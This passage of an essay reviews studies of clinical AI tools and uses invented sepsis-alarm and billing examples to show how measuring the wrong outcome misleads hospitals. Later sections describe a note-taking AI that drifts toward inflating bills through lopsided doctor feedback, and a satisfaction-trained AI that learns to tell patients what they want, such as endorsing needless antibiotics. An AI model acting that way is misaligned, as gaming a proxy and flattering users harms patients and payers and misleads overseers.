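In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026) measured errors. They interviewed four experienced clinicians who teach trainees to hand over patients from the operating theatre to intensive care. The clinicians wanted objective feedback on what trainees forgot to mention. No commercial note-taking tool could match a conversation to their hospital's checklist, so the researchers built their own using a language model. It listens to the handover, writes a note and flags any of the 38 checklist items that nobody discussed.

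The handover tool is a good example of local knowledge producing a useful idea, but its results were less impressive. When two of the researchers read five scripted handovers aloud, the tool made an average of 3.6 errors per note, most often by including incorrect information. Twenty medical students and junior doctors then tried both the tool and a paper checklist in simulations, and the researchers found no significant difference in workload or ease of use.

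Trainees liked having a transcript, and some of the tool's mistakes led to useful discussions about trusting AI too much. Such mistakes could be dangerous on a ward, so a tool that works well for teaching might still be unsuitable for care. The study took place entirely in simulation and didn't compare the tool with a vendor's, so it can't show whether involving the four clinicians made the notes more accurate.

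A larger study of a tool in real use had more positive results but more subjective measures. In *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings*, Schreier, Brandt and colleagues (2025) introduced an AI search tool for patient records at a small hospital in Wisconsin. After launch, 86% of the staff who answered the question were satisfied, and 91% thought the tool was faster than the old system. Among the 19 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after launch, the share satisfied rose from 11% to 79%.

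The researchers report that 93% of the 176 staff with access had used the tool within three months. They ran a little over 4,000 searches in total, or about two per user per week. That may be all they needed, but it hardly suggests that the tool was central to everyone's work. Nobody timed the searches or measured whether patients got better care.

Google and MEDITECH, which makes the hospital's record system, had already built the tool. Their researchers watched staff at work, tested the tool with three staff members before launch and used what they learned mainly to improve training. The staff had some influence on how the tool was introduced but little on its purpose. Calling both this tool and the patients' insulin software "user-centred" would hide a large difference in who made the decisions.

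Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one developer of medical AI. Most welcomed AI tools and thought they saved time, provided the tools met a clinical need and fitted into existing work. Khumalo and Alaqra recommend designing tools with clinicians and cite electronic health records as a warning, since renewing a prescription can take more than 20 steps in some systems.

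Nurses could have told the designers that 20 steps is too many. But some participants also described people relying on AI too much and checking its results less carefully. A tool that fits smoothly into clinicians' work could make this worse, because they have fewer reasons to stop and think about it. Interviews can identify this risk but can't measure how often it leads to a missed tumour.

### A sepsis alarm that staff will answer

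Even so, what staff think of a tool can affect patients. Consider an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's next 1,000 patients will develop it. A vendor offers one alarm, and the nurses help to design two others. All the numbers are invented:

| | Vendor's alarm | Nurses' first design | Nurses' second design |
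|---|---|---|---|
| Total alarms | 300 | 100 | 25 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 45 | 35 | 15 |
| Share of alarms that staff act on | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Sepsis cases treated early | 18 | 28 | 15 |

The vendor's alarm detects the most cases, but staff have learned to ignore it because most of its warnings are false. Although the nurses' first design misses ten more cases than the vendor's alarm, it leads to early treatment for ten more patients.

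The second design is quieter still, and the nurses might well rate it highest, but it is the worst of the three for patients. A hospital would choose the vendor's alarm if it counted only the cases detected, and could choose the second design if it measured only staff satisfaction. To find the best design, the hospital would have to count how many patients were treated in time and, ideally, how many survived. It would also need to try the alarms on similar wards during the same period, since deaths from sepsis can fall for other reasons.

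### Notes that are also bills

AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Doctors have reason to want this, because typing takes time away from patients. In the United States, the note also helps determine the bill, because insurers generally pay more for a visit when the record shows that the patient's problems were more complex.

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, of whom 30 have problems complex enough for a $150 fee. The other 70 visits are worth $100 each. The doctor writes hurried notes that support the higher fee for only 20 patients, so the insurer pays $11,000. Then the practice starts using an AI tool:

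- If the tool records everything relevant, all 30 complex visits qualify and the insurer pays $11,500. The doctor is finally getting the correct fee.
- If the tool also makes ten simple visits look complex, the insurer pays $12,000. It is now paying $500 for work that nobody did.

Bills rise in both cases, so the increase alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. The defence that the notes are more complete is a good one, and complete notes also help the next doctor who sees the patient. An insurer could test this defence by having independent reviewers compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits. If the extra diagnoses came up in the consultation and affected the treatment, the higher fee is fair.

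The greater risk comes from how developers improve the tool. If they train it on doctors' edits to its drafts, the feedback will be lopsided. A doctor is likely to add a missing diagnosis that would increase the fee, but may not notice an unnecessary one and has less reason to delete it. Even if no one intends to overcharge, the tool could gradually learn to write notes that increase fees, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, and doctors would rate it highly for saving them time.

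Patients may pay part of the higher bill and could end up with a misleading medical history. Unlike someone with a badly set insulin pump, the doctor may never learn of either problem.

### Whether a satisfied patient got good care

Patients are end users of healthcare too, and hospitals often ask them how satisfied they were. Their answers are useful because only the patient sees some parts of care. A surgeon can't tell from the operating notes whether the patient understood the risks or spent the night in pain. Patients who trust their doctor and understand the instructions are also more likely to follow them, so a high satisfaction score can be a sign of effective treatment.

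The satisfaction score becomes a problem when a clinic uses it to judge the rest of its care. Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, so when a patient with a cold asks for them, a good doctor refuses and explains why, while a less careful one writes the prescription and gets a better rating. An AI system trained to raise satisfaction could learn to do the same, since people in the experiments on chatbots gave higher ratings to advice that took their side.

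Asking patients later, which worked so well in the shopping assistant experiment, wouldn't help much here. The cold will clear up in a week with or without antibiotics, and the patient will probably give them the credit. Unlike a shopper who can see that a new television isn't 8K, a patient who recovers can't see what would have happened without the pills. The unnecessary prescription also helps bacteria become resistant, and the survey would miss people who later need an antibiotic that no longer works.
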